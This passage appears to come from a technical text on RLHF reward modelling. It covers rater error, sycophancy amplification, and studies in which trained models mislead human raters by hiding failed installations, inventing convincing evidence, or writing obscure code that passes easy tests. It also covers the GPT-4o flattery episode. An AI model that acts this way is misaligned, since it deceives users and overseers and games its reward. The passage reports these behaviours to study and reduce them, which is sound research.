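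In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first measured what happens when an 8-billion-parameter model alternates on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and writing rubrics. After 1,000 steps, every response in a group received the same reward for 44% of prompts, up from 32% at step 200. The policy learns nothing from these groups, because its updates depend on differences in reward within each group.

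Identical rewards can mean either that the rubric misses real differences or that the responses are nearly the same. RACE distinguishes the two cases by measuring how much the responses vary in wording and meaning. It ignores groups of near-identical responses and saves the varied ones to train the rubric writer. It switches to rubric training only when too many groups have uniformly high rewards, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. RACE beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested.

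RACE trains the rubric writer to widen the gap between the responses that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and penalizes it for reversing their order. Like MetaRM, RACE can therefore restore a faded training signal but can't correct a wrong ranking without outside evidence.

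## When the raters misjudge the policy's outputs

Every method so far aims for a reward model that matches the raters' choices. If the raters prefer worse responses, a reward model can match their choices perfectly and still train a bad policy.

### Two errors that add up

The section on the density ratio split the reward model's error into a fitting error and a rater error. With $r_{\text{rater}}$ for the score that would reproduce the raters' choices, the split is

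$$r_\phi - r_{\text{true}} \;=\; \underbrace{(r_\phi - r_{\text{rater}})}_{\text{fitting error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(r_{\text{rater}} - r_{\text{true}})}_{\text{rater error}},$$

and the same sum holds for averages over the current policy's responses. All three scores need the same zero point, which in the three-answer example is an ordinary answer.

More comparisons reduce only the fitting error. Let $P_{\text{rater}}$ be the probability that raters prefer one response to another, and $P_\phi$ the reward model's prediction of it. The expected loss on comparisons from the current policy is

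$$L_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[H(P_{\text{rater}})\big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{rater}}\,\|\,P_\phi)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the raters' choices are and doesn't depend on the reward model. The KL term is zero when the reward model reproduces the raters' probabilities. The true reward appears in neither term, so minimizing this loss moves $r_\phi$ towards $r_{\text{rater}}$, whether developers use fresh comparisons or reweight old ones.

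Raters who consistently apply a mistaken rule still satisfy the covariate-shift assumption. Given enough data, a flexible enough reward model trained with importance weighting or fresh labels will therefore converge to the mistaken rule.

Suppose the raters in the three-answer example score padded answers 3, perhaps because they skim long answers and mistake length for effort. They prefer a padded answer to an ordinary one 95% of the time and to a thorough one 88% of the time, while correct raters would do so 27% and 12% of the time. A reward model that scores ordinary, thorough and padded answers 0, 1 and 3 now fits the raters' preferences exactly. Fresh comparisons from the $\beta=0.5$ policy lead to the same scores, and retraining from the reference policy again gives 72% padded answers and a true reward of −0.60. If developers continue from the latest policy, a second round raises the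 share of padded answers to 99.6%.

Fresh labels also lower the coverage coefficient $C$ in Tang and colleagues' bound to 1, but the bound is still 3.4 points, all of it from rater error.

New labels can do harm, because the fitting error and the rater error can partly cancel. Suppose the old comparisons include few padded answers and the reward model scores such answers 1. The fitting error on them is −2 and the rater error is +4. Training at $\beta=0.5$ gives a true reward of 0.36. Fresh labels remove the fitting error, which raises the score to 3, and the true reward falls to −0.60.

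A KL penalty limits the damage from either kind of error, since the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves. Pessimism offers less protection because, as labels accumulate, the reward model predicts a 3 for padded answers with less uncertainty, and the members of an ensemble trained on those labels make similar predictions.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Random rater mistakes are less harmful. Suppose otherwise correct raters choose at random in 20% of comparisons. They now prefer a thorough answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time instead of 73%, so the fitted gap between the two shrinks from 1 point to 0.78. The ranking stays the same, and the smaller gap acts much like a stronger KL penalty. The remaining uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows. This fits the noisy-label runs by Aouad and colleagues, in which the scaling trend held despite random changes to a third of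 the labels.

A mistake that most raters share doesn't average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement depends on their current state, such as stress or fatigue. If these effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out like noise. But if some states persist and push judgements in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the bias, even when the raters are independent. Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two raters' errors, the average of 1,000 judgements is only as precise as that of about 20 independent ones.

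Quality control based on agreement won't catch a bias that the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label disturbing content may carry the strain over into preference ranking for the same employer. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have no data yet.

Optimization then amplifies shared mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the notation used here, the tilting formula gives

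$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{r_\phi/\beta}\big).$$

Endorsement becomes more common if endorsing responses tend to have larger tilting factors. Shapira and colleagues then assume unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward model, which removes the fitting error if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly. Under weak optimization, whether sycophancy increases or decreases then depends only on the raters. It increases if their average log-odds of preferring an endorsement to a correction are positive.

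A majority preference for endorsement doesn't guarantee that optimization will increase sycophancy. Suppose 90% of endorsing responses each beat a correction 55% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 5% of the time. The average log-odds are −0.11, so weak optimization makes the policy less sycophantic. But once $\beta$ falls below about 3, sycophancy rises above its starting level, because the absurd endorsements are now rare and the plausible ones still have a small advantage.

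Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour endorsement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They sampled 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with the reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, the responses chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling became more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This matches the direction the theory predicts, but the scores came from reward models, not people, so they combine rater error with fitting error.

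### Raters who see only part of the work

Even careful raters make systematic errors when they can't see everything the policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an assistant that works on a computer while raters read only a log. The paper assumes that raters form a belief about what happened, estimate its value, and choose between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry model.

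With unlimited comparisons, and a log that depends only on what happened, RLHF learns the raters' estimates exactly. It then favours the policy whose work looks best. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the raters estimate it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which they overestimate its work, counting underestimates as zero, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

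$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

If the policy that looks best to the raters isn't actually the best, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. The raters must either overestimate its work more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An overjustifying policy gives up some real value to make a better impression, for example by filling the log with details that the user would rather not see. The same argument applies to DPO.

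In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that not attempting the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6. The log is silent both when the assistant did nothing and when it hid a failure. Raters who think that 10% of silent logs hide a failure value a silent log at −0.6. Suppressing errors therefore raises the apparent value of a failure from −5 to −0.6 while lowering its true value to −6. A successful installation shows up in the log either way, so suppressing errors looks like the better strategy.

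The raters' belief may have been accurate at the start. If the reference policy hid failures in 10% of its silent logs, the raters overrated those logs by 5.4 points and underrated the rest by 0.6, so their average error was zero. Once the policy always attempts the installation and suppresses error messages, every silent log hides a failure, and the raters overrate silent logs by 5.4 points on average. The raters also face a covariate shift, because they interpret silent logs in a way that suited the old policy. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy would vanish if raters knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

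If developers knew what the raters believed, they could build those beliefs into the reward model's loss. In four tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it in three, one of them by luck according to the paper. In the fourth, different reward functions would have produced identical choices, so no number of comparisons could have distinguished them. Without such ambiguity, a small mistake about the raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the learned reward. Finding out what the raters believe is harder, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system.

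### When raters change their minds

The covariate-shift assumption can still hold when a policy's outputs become more persuasive. If polished padding would always have fooled the raters, a policy that produces more of it changes the inputs but not the labelling rule. Concept shift occurs when raters judge the same pair differently than before, for example because they have come to trust the polished style after weeks of reading it.

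Importance weighting also fails here, because the preference probability no longer cancels out of the weight. If raters used to prefer a padded answer to an ordinary one 27% of the time and now prefer it 95% of the time, the reweighted data still give a rate of 27%.

In this case the old judgements were better, so fresh labels would introduce the error. But if raters discover that silent logs now usually hide failures and start marking those logs down, the new labels are better than the old comparisons. Developers can detect a change in the raters' judgements by including some old pairs in each new batch, but they need outside evidence to know which labels to trust.

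### A study with timed human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

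They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three rewards. For question answering, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, so the reward was whether a program passed its two easiest tests.

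The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, didn't know which policy had written an output, and never saw the same question twice. For each task, the raters judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions.

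| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column includes only questions that both policies got wrong, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the increase. The raters didn't become careless either. Readers used their full three minutes for both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

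After training, the question-answering models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the initial policy's passed 58.3%, but only the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote.

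These results don't establish concept shift. A rater who always trusts fluent arguments with statistics would make more mistakes after the policy is trained, even if the rater's standards stayed the same.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the training setup, though not the general claim that optimizing for approval rewards a model for misleading people. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. Training could reward little besides plausibility, because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it.

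They reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

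Wen and colleagues stand by their interpretation. In their reply, which appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

The critique seriously weakens the question-answering results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. A reward model that isn't given the passage makes large errors in predicting the judgments of raters who can read it, so the policy may have learned to exploit those errors and misled people as a side effect. The critique doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers.

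The programming result is stronger. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The two-test reward also correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters correlated with each other (0.63). The policy seems to have exploited a real weakness in the raters' judgement here.

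### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and the company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

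These ratings came from people using deployed models, so they covered the kinds of responses those models give. Before release, OpenAI also tested the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

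The case shows that people can approve of a policy's latest outputs even when the policy has a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the fault. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

Chatbot users also differ from hired raters because they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may hold the false belief the prompt expresses. Having someone else label the responses would reduce this effect, but not a general preference for supportive answers.

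Other studies disagree about how much people like sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

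In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary version. The paper suggests that companies may already have set sycophancy near the level users prefer. If so, approval would reward more sycophancy only up to that level, which could still be higher than is good for them.

Evidence about other faults is also mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, paltering (misleading people with true statements) increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined responses that might undermine users' judgement. Users sometimes rated such conversations favourably, but best-of-$n$ selection with a standard preference model did not reduce these responses or increase them much.

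### Measuring the two errors separately

Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect rater error, because $r_{\text{rater}} = r_{\text{true}}$ by construction. Random label noise doesn't change this, because the labels still centre on the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. A simulation can include rater error only if the simulated rater differs from the standard used for evaluation, as in Lang and colleagues' tests.

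With real raters, developers can separate the errors by making two comparisons on the same outputs:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy on tasks with checkable answers, and keep pairs in which one response is right and the other wrong.
2. Ask the usual raters to judge them, with the usual instructions and time limits. Measure how often the reward model agrees with the raters.
3. Measure how often the raters prefer the response that an independent check shows to be right.
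4. Repeat both measurements on the reference policy's responses.

If the reward model agrees with the raters less often than before, collecting new labels or reweighting the existing data may help. If the raters choose the right response less often, developers need more accurate judgements. About 400 pairs are enough to measure each rate with a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points.

The table shows the test results for both versions of the three-answer example at $\beta=0.5$. It counts pairs of different types and compares rankings, treating the response most raters prefer as their choice.

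| Source of the error | Reward model agrees with raters | Raters agree with true ranking | Reward model agrees with true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 9% | 100% | 9% |
| Raters | 100% | 9% | 9% |

Comparing the reward model directly with the true ranking gives 9% in both cases, so developers can't use that comparison to choose a remedy. Individual raters are less consistent than the majority, so in practice developers should judge the reward model's agreement with raters against the raters' agreement with each other.

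The test's main weakness is that it requires checkable answers, and rater error may be worse on tasks that lack them. For everyday work, developers could compare users' ratings with the quality of what those users then produce. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) studies this kind of question for sycophantic assistants.

### Giving raters more help

Developers can reduce rater error directly by giving raters more time, better tools, criticism from other AI models and answers that can be checked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking, expert labels and access to sources when raters prefer fluent wrong answers, and controlling for length when they prefer long answers.

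There is some evidence for this approach. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the reading dataset's answer key, so people could answer its questions reliably under better conditions. Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that access to the passage also matters, though it used a reward model as the judge.

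Giving raters tools may not be enough. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run code, yet they approved 47.9% of the trained policy's wrong programs. Automatic checks also have to be thorough, because the policy learned to write wrong programs that passed two easy tests.

AI assistance could help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. Wen and colleagues list methods that break a task into parts, generate test cases, criticize an answer or have two models debate it, but they note that most studies of these methods don't test them on subtle, misleading errors. An AI critic may also miss the policy's errors, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

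Help that only partly corrects the raters' overestimate of padded answers can still raise the true reward. Reducing the overestimate from 4 points to 3 raises the true reward at $\beta=0.5$ from −0.60 to 0.06. But at $\beta=0.25$ the true reward is −0.70, because the raters still score padded answers above thorough ones. If the overestimate falls to 1.5 points, they score thorough answers higher, and the true reward at $\beta=0.25$ is 0.82.

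Careful judgements cost more, so developers may afford them for only some comparisons. Mixing them with cheaper labels dilutes their effect. If 20% of the labels come from correct raters and 80% from raters who overrate padding by 4 points, padded answers still beat ordinary ones 82% of the time. Developers would do better to keep the careful labels separate and use them to measure and correct the errors in the cheaper ones. They also need to collect careful labels on the current policy's responses, because those on old responses may contain no example of the mistake the policy has since learned to exploit.
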